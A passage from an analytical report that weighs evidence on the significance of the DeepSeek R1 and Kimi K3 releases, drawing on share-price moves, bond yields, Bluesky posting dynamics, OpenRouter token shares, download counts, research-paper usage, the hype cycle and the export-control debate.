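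By the same dating, Hong Kong's Thursday session ended before the release. Zhipu fell 28% on Friday, after losing about 10% on Thursday. Rumours of K3 may have caused some of Thursday's fall, but Zhipu had also just sold about $4 billion of new shares, as its law firm Linklaters (2026) announced on 13 July, and a large sale of new shares often lowers the price.

Zhipu's shares were also very volatile. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that on 12 June they closed 45% below their peak of two weeks earlier, as the date neared when some early investors would be free to sell. MiniMax lost 53% in the same two weeks. On 22 June Zhipu rose by as much as 40%. The 28% fall was still Zhipu's largest in one day since listing, so K3 very probably mattered, but the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much.

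There were other reasons for American shares to fall. Alphabet lost 4% on Thursday after reports that it was delaying a flagship AI model, according to Towfighi and Isidore (2026), in *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances*. That is more than half of its loss in Taboga's table. The memory-chip maker Micron had dropped over 30% since late June, though it was still up almost 200% for the year. Overnight American attacks in Iran had raised the price of oil and revived fears of inflation. The reported losses also depended on the time of day. The 2% fall in the headline was the Nasdaq's soon after Friday's opening, but the Nasdaq 100 was down only 1.0% when Gordon checked it at 2 p.m.

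Taboga's caveats include the chip sell-off, the war and the company results that investors were assessing in both windows. He does not try to isolate the effect of either release. He also notes that the effect could have been larger than the falls, because good news on the same days could have hidden part of it. The contrast between Chinese and American companies is more robust than any single figure. On Friday alone, Zhipu lost 28% and MiniMax 16%, while no American company in the table lost more than 6.5% over both days.

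### Why R1 took a week and K3 took a day

The stock market reacted late to R1 even though information about the model was already available. Surface Area's *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar* gives a day-by-day account. DeepSeek announced the model on Monday 20 January, and several technology sites covered it. By Wednesday people had tried it and mostly agreed that it was good. That day Joe Weisenthal, who hosts a Bloomberg podcast, asked on X whether anyone was changing how they valued AI companies or the makers of AI equipment. Prices hardly moved on Thursday or Friday, although worries about the same question shook the market the following Monday. By Sunday, many people on social media expected Nvidia to fall heavily the next morning.

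Taboga attributes the delay to the slow spread of usage figures and analyses, while Albergotti (2025), in *The real DeepSeek revelation*, blames exaggerated claims that spread online over the weekend. R1 also came out the same week that President Trump announced a possible $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure, which was good news for chipmakers and may have hidden an earlier reaction.

Investors learned little about costs that weekend, because DeepSeek had published the $6 million figure a month earlier. They did learn that many people were downloading the app and that other investors were worried. Knowing that others are worried can move prices by itself, since anyone who expects others to sell on Monday has a reason to sell first.

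Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubted that DeepSeek caused the crash. He found the week's delay hard to explain and noted that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips. He suspected, but admitted he could not prove, that someone had tipped off traders about Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later on the day of the crash. Shares in Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, did not fall again after the announcement, as though investors had already allowed for it.

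Other share-price falls count against the tariff explanation. According to Insurance Journal, shares in power companies such as Vistra and Constellation Energy also fell, because they had been expected to supply the new data centres. Lower demand for computing is a more obvious reason to sell a power company than a tariff on Taiwanese chips. Deutsche Bank observed that shares in some companies that use AI rose, which makes sense if investors expected AI to become cheaper. Tariff rumours could still have added to TSMC's 12% loss.

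Arena's blind comparisons came out at the same time as K3, so investors had outside evidence within hours. Quartz (2026) reported the comparisons together with the falls in share prices. Investors also had the example of R1 to suggest how a strong Chinese model might affect technology shares, many of which were already falling. But their quick reaction was not necessarily well informed, because it came before the weights were released, before the British and American cybersecurity tests, and before anyone outside Moonshot had used K3 for long.

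### Treasury yields

Share prices depend on the prospects of particular companies, whereas government bond yields depend partly on expectations about the whole economy. In theory, people who expect to be far richer in the future, or who expect not to survive, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher long-term interest rates to attract their money. If an AI release made either outcome seem more likely, yields should rise.

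In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found instead that yields on long-term US government bonds tended to fall around major releases. Almost all the models they studied were closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many open-weight releases. It covers 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. Its window runs from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, which allows for leaks and for delayed reactions like the one to R1.

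Such long windows overlap. Together the 47 windows contain 1,457 days, but the whole period has only about 700 trading days, so a typical day falls inside two of them. Björkegren deals with this by treating each day's change in yield as a sum:

Δyₜ = μ + Σᵢ oₜ₋ᵢ + Σⱼ cₜ₋ⱼ + εₜ.

Here μ is the average daily change over the period, and εₜ is the part the model doesn't explain. The sums cover the open release dates i and closed release dates j whose windows include day t. Each o is the typical extra change a given number of days before or after an open release, and each c is the same for a closed release. Adding the o's from day −15 to day +15 gives the total movement around an open release.

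Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the movements roughly cancelled out. Among open releases, it made no meaningful difference whether the developer was Chinese.

The gap between open and closed releases is the firmest result, with less than a 1% probability of arising by chance in the main specification. The rise around open releases is much less certain. With windows of five days on each side, it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Björkegren compared the releases with 5,000 random sets of dates, and when he used median changes, most of the paths for open releases lay within the range that random dates usually produce. He found hints that American technology shares do worse around open releases than around closed ones, but those results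 were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

The estimates are also suspiciously large. Multiplying the closed effect by 24 releases implies that 30-year yields would have fallen by more than three percentage points in under three years, and the open releases would have added back at least two and a half. Long-term yields averaged only about 4.25% in the period that Andrews and Farboodi studied. Björkegren notes that it is odd for open and closed releases to have opposite effects when their technology is so similar, and that his results depend on release dates being unrelated to anything else that moves yields. His study is a reason to watch for differences between open and closed releases, but it is almost no help in judging a single release such as R1. His data end before K3, and he left out Moonshot's earlier models.

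### Was January 2025 an overreaction?

Many people immediately thought the DeepSeek sell-off was an overreaction. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported that view the day after the crash, when Nvidia was already regaining some of its losses. The Nasdaq 100 recovered all of its losses within days, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted*. A year later, Insurance Journal reported that Nvidia had risen 58% from its price after the crash. The gain from its price before the crash was about 31%. Insurance Journal also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called the episode a "massive overreaction".

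The business results were stronger still. Sellers had feared that big technology companies would cut their spending on AI, but analysts came to expect about $475 billion of capital spending from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet in 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, and later passed $96 billion. In August Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for its next financial year, and its shares rose 6.8%, according to Reuters' *Nvidia ignites chip stock rally as forecast shows AI boom is intact* (2026).

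Nvidia also recovered from the fall that followed K3. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Hits First Record Since May As Value Nears $6 Trillion* described a rally of nearly 25% from a low in late July to a record at the start of October. Mint's *Nvidia on fire again after massive $1 trn wipe out recently* added that the record lasted only part of the day and that the shares closed just below their May peak. Investors were excited about AI agents and a record $150 billion increase in Nvidia's share buyback programme, neither of which shows how significant K3 was.

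#### Cheaper AI and total demand

Fortune (2025) reported that on the day of the crash, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger both offered the effect now called the Jevons paradox as a reason why cheaper AI need not hurt chipmakers. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheap steam power.

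It holds only if demand responds strongly enough to price. Suppose that better engineering cuts the computing needed per token by a factor f and that prices fall in proportion. If the elasticity of demand is e, people use f^e times as many tokens, so total computing changes by a factor of

f^e / f = f^(e − 1).

Total computing rises if the elasticity e is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. With a tenfold gain in efficiency and an elasticity of 1.5, people use about 32 times as many tokens and need 3.2 times as much computing. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 3.2 times as many tokens and need less than a third of the computing. Investors could not tell from the paradox alone which case applied.

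Lee argued in the same week that demand was likely to be very elastic. The cost of computing had plunged for 60 years while Intel and Nvidia grew, and reasoning models give better answers when they can use more tokens. Taboga thinks events proved this right, because use of AI models and Nvidia's revenue both rose enormously. The revenue figures are consistent with the Jevons argument, but they do not isolate the effect of lower prices. Models also became much better after R1, and people would have used more computing for that reason even if prices had not changed. The argument is also about the amount of computing, while Nvidia's share price depends on profit. Deutsche Bank noted that investors were also asking whether chipmakers could keep their very large margins.

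#### What the recovery can prove

A share price can be right when news breaks and still look wrong a year later. Suppose Nvidia's shares were worth 100 before the news, and investors then saw a 34% chance that cheap models would halve their value and a 66% chance that nothing would change. The fair price would be 100 − 0.34 × 50 = 83, a fall of 17%. If the danger passed, as it would about two times in three, the shares would recover and people would call the fall an overreaction, even though 83 had been the right price.

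The recovery in the first few days is slightly better evidence of overreaction than the 58% gain, because less unrelated news had arrived by then. But it is one case, and a stock often rises after a bad day even if the fall left it fairly priced. Showing that investors usually overreact to surprise AI releases would require many such shocks, with prices rebounding on average.

Whether a 34% chance of such a large loss was reasonable depends on what people knew on 27 January. Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* argues that investors had good reason to see through the hype, since the cost of running AI was already falling sharply across the industry. Albergotti made nearly the same point the day after the crash, so it does not rely on hindsight. But the claim that better AI needs ever more chips was in doubt. Lee, who rejected the DeepSeek explanation,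 thought the trend towards ever-larger models had lost momentum in 2024, and the Tufts article accepts that reasoning models raised a fair question about it.

The timing of the fall is the strongest evidence that investors got something wrong. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January, but DeepSeek's cost figures were already public by the previous Friday. If those figures justified the fall, much of it should have happened by then. Unless the weekend's download figures justified cutting Nvidia's value by hundreds of billions of dollars, its shares were either too expensive on Friday or too cheap on Monday. Monday's price is more likely to have been wrong, because V3's training cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, but nobody can say how far off it was.

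### What prices can tell a forecaster

A share price moves when news differs from what investors expected, and only as far as the news affects that company's profits. A capable model that everyone expects may therefore not move share prices. DeepSeek's V4 offered strong performance at very low prices in April 2026, but Gordon noted that it did not shock markets as its predecessor had. The 17% fall in Nvidia's share price was not evidence that R1 was better than its benchmark scores suggested, because investors were looking at the same scores.

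Share prices are more useful for testing competing explanations. If computing needs have dropped, shares in chipmakers and power companies should fall and those in heavy users of AI should rise. If a new supplier has arrived, shares in companies that sell similar models should fall. A forecaster can write down these predictions before looking at the prices, which makes it harder to invent an explanation to fit them afterwards.

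The size of a price move means little unless we know how much that share normally moves. Nvidia often moves by 2 or 3% in a day, so its 4.6% loss over the two days around K3 was not far out of the ordinary. The 17% fall in a single day was clearly outside its normal range.

Some of the companies with the most at stake have no share price. DeepSeek and Moonshot were private when they released R1 and K3, respectively. Taboga cites a report that, in the days after K3 came out, Moonshot was seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. Without an earlier market price, that figure cannot show how much of the value K3 added.

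## Public attention, downloads and use

Share prices reflect how investors reacted to R1 and K3. There are also early figures for how everyone else reacted, including posts, app installs, downloads of the weights and requests. Public attention to R1 collapsed within weeks, but use of open-weight models grew for the next year and a half. Much of that growth went to developers other than DeepSeek.

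### Posts about DeepSeek on Bluesky

*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) examines how 17 communities on the social network Bluesky reacted to R1. The researchers found the communities through starter packs, which are lists of recommended accounts that users share. Six communities were linked to AI, including AI researchers and activists for and against it, and the other eleven were academic disciplines. The communities ranged from 277 to 3,535 members. The researchers collected the members' posts from January 2025 to August 2026 and searched them for "deepseek".

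People may post about DeepSeek because the accounts they follow are doing so, or because of something outside the network, such as a news report. Huynh and colleagues separated these causes with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Each user is "susceptible" before posting about DeepSeek, "infected" for 24 hours after a post, and then "recovered". A susceptible user starts posting at the rate

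βe + μ,

where e is the number of "infected" accounts the user follows, β is the influence of each one, and μ is the rate at which people start posting for outside reasons.

The key ratio is μ on the day of the news divided by its usual level. The researchers estimated the first figure only from users who followed nobody "infected", since those users had no one in the network to copy, and the second from a quiet period. A ratio of 100 means that people started posting for outside reasons at 100 times the usual rate.

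The ratio βλ/γ measures spread between users. Here γ is the rate at which people stop posting, and λ measures how strongly the network of who follows whom can amplify a topic. A conversation can grow by itself when the ratio is above 1, but below 1 it dies out unless outside news keeps it going.

| Community | Members who posted about DeepSeek | Direct response, as a multiple of the usual rate | Spread between users at the peak |
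|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 10.7% | 18.9 | 1.37 |
| Activists for AI | 19.8% | 111.7 | 1.81 |
| Activists against AI | 16.0% | 109.6 | 1.08 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 77.5 | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 341.6 | 1.03 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505.0 | 1.40 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76.1 | 0.74 |

The direct response was 505 times the usual rate among sociologists and anthropologists but only 19 times among AI researchers. Yet AI researchers were four times as likely to post about DeepSeek at all. Their multiple was the smallest because they already talked about the company, while hardly any sociologists did. If one sociologist in a million normally starts posting about DeepSeek in a given hour, a 505-fold rise brings that to only about one in 2,000. The ratio is therefore a good measure of how far the news reached people who normally ignored the subject,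 but a poor measure of how much they cared. It is also unstable when the usual rate is close to zero, and it can't be calculated for physicists, plant scientists and marine biologists, who had not mentioned DeepSeek in the quiet period.

The two groups of activists had almost the same direct response, but the conversation spread much further among supporters of AI and peaked more than a day later. A simple count of posts would not have shown this difference.

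#### The early rise among specialists

Shortly after R1's release on 20 January 2025, posts rose slightly in the four groups closest to the subject: AI research, general AI discussion, computer science and engineering. Posts in the other groups stayed largely flat until 27 January, the day of the stock-market shock. Posts in almost every group then peaked within two days.

Attention to R1 rose among specialists a week before it rose more widely, so an early rise among specialists could be a useful warning. But Huynh and colleagues chose R1 because attention to it ended in a large spike. They did not look for small rises among specialists that never spread, so their study cannot show how often such a rise leads to wider attention.

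Mentions of DeepSeek then fell to a low, flat baseline and had no comparable peak through the end of July 2026, although DeepSeek released V4 in that period. Posts about Claude rose in early 2026, before any of the Claude events that the researchers tracked, and stayed high. Steady discussion suggests regular use more strongly than a spike does, though posts alone cannot confirm it.

The study has other considerable limits. Starter packs favour prominent accounts, so the 17 communities are not representative of Bluesky users, who are themselves not representative of the public. The study leaves out people who read about R1 without posting, and people who discussed it on other networks or in China. It counts posts that mocked DeepSeek the same as posts that praised it. Its model allows for only one burst of outside news, on 27 January, so it wrongly attributes the specialists' early reaction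 to spread between users. For the general AI group, the model overestimated the number of people taking part by a factor of 2.4. The researchers did not track Kimi, so there are no equivalent figures for K3.

### App rankings and Moonshot's pause

A year after DeepSeek's app led Apple's US chart, it was outside the top 500 and ChatGPT was back in first place, according to Siegler's *DeepSought* (2026). App charts mostly reflect recent installations, so an app falls when new installations slow, even if everyone who installed it still uses it. Rankings can also change quickly for unrelated reasons. When Siegler wrote, a social network called UpScrolled was close to overtaking ChatGPT because of TikTok's sale to American investors. The US chart also left out people who used DeepSeek's app in other countries, and anyone who used R1 through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services or on their own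 hardware.

A different sign of demand for K3 was that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on 19 July 2026, three days after the release. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reported that the pause applied to consumer subscriptions. The Indian Express' *China’s Moonshot AI pauses new signups for Kimi K3* quoted the company as saying that demand had come "close to the limits of our current capacity" within 48 hours. Moonshot gave existing subscribers priority and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches. It also split its membership into separate plans for general use and coding to allocate computing more precisely.

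The pause shows that demand was close to what Moonshot could supply, but it does not show how large either was. A company with more chips could have kept selling to the same number of customers. K3 also needs an unusual amount of computing power because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and gives long answers, so fewer users are enough to fill a given number of chips. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) presented the pause as a sign of China's difficulties with AI chips.

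Moonshot also had a substantial business before K3, with annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026 according to Taboga, so some of the strain may have come from existing customers trying the new model. After Moonshot published the weights in late July, other companies could run K3 on their own chips, an advantage that Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* emphasized. From then on, Moonshot's subscriptions covered only part of K3's use.

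### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, records how much text each one processes. Taboga used these records to estimate weekly volumes around the two releases, in trillions of tokens. The last column shows the remainder.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
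| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four American companies' volume grew almost 40-fold in 18 months, while everything else grew more than 200-fold. But in the year after R1 came out, the four companies' share fell by only two percentage points. The large drop came in the first half of 2026, when customers could choose from many more strong open-weight models. K3 probably contributed little to that drop, since it had been out for only four days at the start of the last week in the table and Moonshot was already short of capacity.

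Use of DeepSeek's models lasted much longer than the attention they received. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter each month. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for up to 75.6% of the tokens used by those ten in June 2025, five months after the spike on Bluesky. By January 2026 DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, and Xiaomi's had risen from zero to 27.2% with a model released the month before. OpenRouter users can evidently switch models very quickly.

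In December 2025, OpenRouter's staff and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published their own analysis, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). Open-weight models had reached about a third of all tokens by then, and the paper described roughly 30% as the "equilibrium". Within eight months, however, models other than the four companies' closed ones made up 77% of tokens. That figure includes closed models from smaller companies, but the increase is too large for them to account for all of it.

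OpenRouter's data have three main biases. Its users want access to many models and can switch easily. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT's app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Part of the growth in the totals reflects the growth of OpenRouter itself.

Token counts also don't measure users or completed tasks. Reasoning models and agents use far more tokens per task than older chatbots did, and a wordy model such as K3 gains token share without completing more tasks.

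Token prices also vary widely. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, although open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance. If those prices had still applied in July 2026, the four American companies would have received about 70% of the money spent on OpenRouter while handling 23% of the tokens. This is a rough calculation, because prices change and some of the remaining tokens went to models that weren't open-weight. But it shows that a company can lose most of its share of tokens and keep most of its share of revenue.

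Some customers moved their spending. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Cases like this are better evidence of commercial significance than token counts, but there are fewer of them, and companies that switch back are less likely to announce the change.

### Downloads and derivative models

Organisations that run an open-weight model on their own computers do not appear in OpenRouter's records. Many of them get the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models there. By May 2026 users had downloaded R1 24.8 million times, more than any other model with over 250 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads in less than four months. DeepSeek's models together gained 118 million downloads after July 2025,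 by which time few people on Bluesky were still discussing the company.

Alibaba's Qwen was by far the most downloaded model family, with 942 million downloads by March 2026, but no Qwen release caused a market shock like R1's or K3's. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. A program that fetches a small model for every automated test adds to the count each time, while a company that downloads R1 once and serves a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of downloads, which favours Qwen over DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose main models are very large. The count also leaves out downloads from other sites such as ModelScope.

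To correct for size and age, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most-downloaded model of similar size at the same number of days after release. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.64 after a week and 9.55 after 90 days, while MiniMax's M2.1 fell from 4.16 to 0.78 over the same period. Anyone judging by the first week would have expected M2.1 to do better. These two models were chosen from many, so they show that early downloads can mislead, but not how often.

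Derivatives are models that other people make by training an existing one further. They take more effort than a download, so they are better evidence that someone found the original useful. Qwen was the basis of 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face by February 2026. DeepSeek had far fewer, and Lambert and Brand conclude that people mostly used its large models as they were. But the count misses derivatives that companies keep private, and a hobbyist's experiment counts the same as a commercial product. For example, the version of DeepSeek V3 that the American company Deep Cogito released in November 2025, and presented as the leading US open-weight model, counts as one derivative.

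R1 also influenced what other developers published, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026). Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models and other releases there in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as much as before. Moonshot's change of strategy after R1 supports this account but does not show that R1 caused all the growth. Hugging Face benefits when companies publish more models, and the ATOM Report grew out of a campaign for stronger American open models, so neither source is disinterested.

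### Models used in research papers

Scientific papers usually name the models used in the research, which makes them a slower but more deliberate record of use. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million papers for model names and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. About a third of the papers containing a matching name, such as "solar", did not refer to a language model. Of the rest, about a fifth mentioned models without using any.

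Dunivin then separated papers that used one family of models from papers that used several. Researchers who use several are often comparing them rather than choosing a tool for a job. Among papers that used one family, the share using open-weight models reached 44.0% in the first half of 2026, while the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%. DeepSeek accounted for a small part of the change, and Kimi for almost none.

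| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 | 5.59 trillion | 14.37 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| Downloads of its most popular model above 250 billion parameters, by May 2026 | 3.8 million | 24.8 million | 11.7 million |
| Share of papers that used one family, 2026 | 22.0% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Share of papers that used several families, 2026 | 62.1% | 26.2% | 4.8% |

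DeepSeek led Qwen on OpenRouter, where users don't run the models themselves, and among downloads of very large models. Qwen led in research, probably in part because it comes in small versions that a university can run cheaply. DeepSeek appeared in only 3% of the papers that used one model family but in a quarter of those that used several, so many researchers evidently thought it worth testing.

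Papers take months or years to write and publish, so those from early 2026 reflect older choices of model. Kimi's share is therefore likely to rise, and Dunivin's data end before K3 came out. The classifier that separates papers that use a model from those that only mention it was about 89% accurate. The data also exclude people who use AI to write or code without studying it. Researchers at Chinese institutions account for a disproportionate share of the growth in open-weight use.

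### Gartner's hype cycle

People often describe a burst of excitement followed by disappointment as a hype cycle. The consultancy Gartner introduced the best-known version in 1995. In it, expectations of a new technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where ordinary users adopt the technology. According to Gartner, the cycle often takes three to five years, and some technologies never complete it.

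The S-curve, the older model of adoption, tracks how many people have taken up a technology, a number that rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) explain that the hype cycle mostly describes the period before that curve begins. They add that the hype cycle is hard to test because its vertical axis may stand for expectations or for visibility. Researchers have used patents, media coverage and internet searches as substitute measures, and these need not rise and fall together.

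Evidence for the hype cycle is mixed. Shi and Herniman describe a study of several thousand statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of hype dynamics for all three technologies it covered. But Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle's curve in Gartner's own data and found "incongruences". They suggested that researchers instead look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of adoption.

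The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which Machine Learning Times republished. According to the website TechRecipe, only a few of more than 200 technologies, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, developed as predicted, and more than 50 appeared on the charts just once. The Economist extended his work in 2024 and found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went through the whole cycle, while many others came into wide use without a dramatic rise and fall. Both reviews relied on Gartner's judgment of where technologies sat on the curve. The critic David Gerard says promoters of failed technologies like the cycle because it implies that success will come.

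#### Whether R1 and K3 fit the curve

R1 loosely fits the first part of the cycle, since attention rose and then collapsed. But this happened within weeks, and mentions of DeepSeek on Bluesky never recovered. A count of mentions also cannot show disappointment, because people stop talking about things they are happily using. DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter was highest in June 2025, when the cycle would predict a trough.

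The answer also depends on whether the cycle is applied to R1 or to generative AI as a whole. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and soon replaced it with newer models, so R1 had no time to reach a plateau. Generative AI as a whole is closer to what Gartner had in mind, and Gartner placed it in the trough in 2025 (BigDATAwire, 2025). Yet weekly volume on OpenRouter rose 14-fold in the year to January 2026. Gartner may still have been right about expectations, since companies can be disappointed with the returns from AI and still use more of it. In its 2026 edition, Gartner reported that concerns about generative AI had moved from what models can do to whether applications are reliable and profitable.

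It is too early to judge K3's significance. By Gartner's usual timing, a technology that appeared in July 2026 would not reach its plateau until 2029 to 2031, and Moonshot had already released K3.1 Pro by October 2026. Falling interest in K3 would not show that it was unimportant, because most news fades whether or not it was important.

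## How US-China rivalry affects the reading of a release

Private companies made R1 and K3, but people in the United States and China soon treated the models as evidence about the two countries. That takes more assumptions than judging the models themselves. People who see K3 as proof that China has caught up assume that Moonshot did most of the work itself, while those who see it as proof that export controls have failed assume something about which chips Moonshot used. Within a week of K3's release, US officials had challenged both assumptions.

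### The "Sputnik moment"

In late January 2025 Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, described R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. In early 2024 an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* had already used the phrase for an American product, calling ChatGPT "yet another Sputnik moment" for China.

Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, rejected the comparison with Sputnik in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. He wrote that the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek depended on American hardware. He also saw AI as a continuing contest that no single achievement could decide. Adam Segal, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The President’s Inbox Recap*, also said that AI has no endpoint like the moon landing.

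Atalan still thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the releases, because three other Chinese laboratories had announced strong models at about the same time. He offered no evidence beyond the timing. The Lunar New Year fell on 29 January that year, and companies had their own reasons to publish before the holiday.

The real Sputnik was good evidence of one Soviet skill, but many Americans took it as evidence of general Soviet superiority. They had some reason to worry, because a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead to the United States. But in September 1956 an American army team had flown a rocket that could probably have reached orbit if its last stage had carried fuel. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months after Sputnik. In *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), the historian Robert Divine describes President Eisenhower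 as confident of American strength but unable to calm the public. Part of that confidence came from secret photographs from U-2 spy planes.

The "missile gap" that followed was a larger error. In late 1957 US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, using spy satellite photographs, they estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. Analysts knew that the missile worked and had assumed that the Soviet Union would build many of them. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this assumption by boasting about production. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign, as Christopher Preble recounts in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004).

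Inferring a national lead from one excellent model also means guessing about things nobody has counted, such as chips and unreleased models. AI models are easier to examine than Sputnik's rocket, which no American could inspect, because anyone with enough hardware can run R1 or K3. Running a model shows how good it is but not how its developer made it.

National pride also affected R1's reception in China. Crowds visited the home village of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, over the holiday, according to Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* (2025), and in February Liang attended a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping. Gordon reported that telecoms companies then began to promote DeepSeek's models, followed by consumer companies and local officials. Some of R1's spread in China therefore resulted from its political importance, which makes it weaker evidence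 of the model's quality.

### What the releases show about export controls

Many people concluded from R1 that export controls had failed. To know that, one would have to compare R1 with the models Chinese companies would have made without the controls, and nobody can observe those.

In Froman (2025), *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction*, Rush Doshi, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, divided commentators into two camps. "Downplayers" thought that DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips and that export controls would matter more as computing needs grew. "Hypers" thought that DeepSeek had evaded the controls, overcome them through innovation, or both. Doshi thought it was too early to weaken the controls, and that the facts might eventually justify tightening them.

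R1 was mostly a test of the early export controls. Until October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 chips used for V3. Finance.ua's *Китайские технологические гиганты переносят обучение ИИ-моделям за границу из-за санкций США*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, describes DeepSeek as an exception among Chinese developers because it had built up a large Nvidia cluster before the bans. R1 therefore showed that one well-prepared company could still get close to the frontier with chips it had bought in time. Controls also take effect slowly, because old chips keep working and the disadvantage grows only as rivals buy better ones.

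K3 came out much later, but its hardware is in dispute. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars Nvidia from selling to China, and had used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (Exame, 2026) noted that he published no evidence. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House's account. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said his own research had found that Moonshot, DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300.

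What K3 shows about controls depends on which account is right:

- If Moonshot smuggled the chips, K3 shows that enforcement was weak. It does not show that a Chinese company can do without the chips.
- If Moonshot rented them abroad, the rules had a gap. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies, which was legal at the time.
- If Moonshot managed with older or Chinese-made chips, K3 is much better evidence that controls have lost their force.

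Renting chips remotely was common enough to make the second account plausible. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

#### The case that controls still bind

Companies would not bother to train abroad if they could get equally good chips at home. Liang told Chinese media in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips." As a Chinese executive, he has a reason to complain about export controls, but his statement fits how other companies behaved. Atalan expected the chip shortage to mainly affect running models for customers, which also takes a lot of computing. Moonshot paused new subscriptions three days after K3's release, which fits that prediction.

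A short lag is also compatible with a serious shortage of chips. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. Suppose a Chinese company has equally good methods but a third of its rivals' training compute. Its lag is then

ln 3 / ln 6 ≈ 0.61 years, or about seven months.

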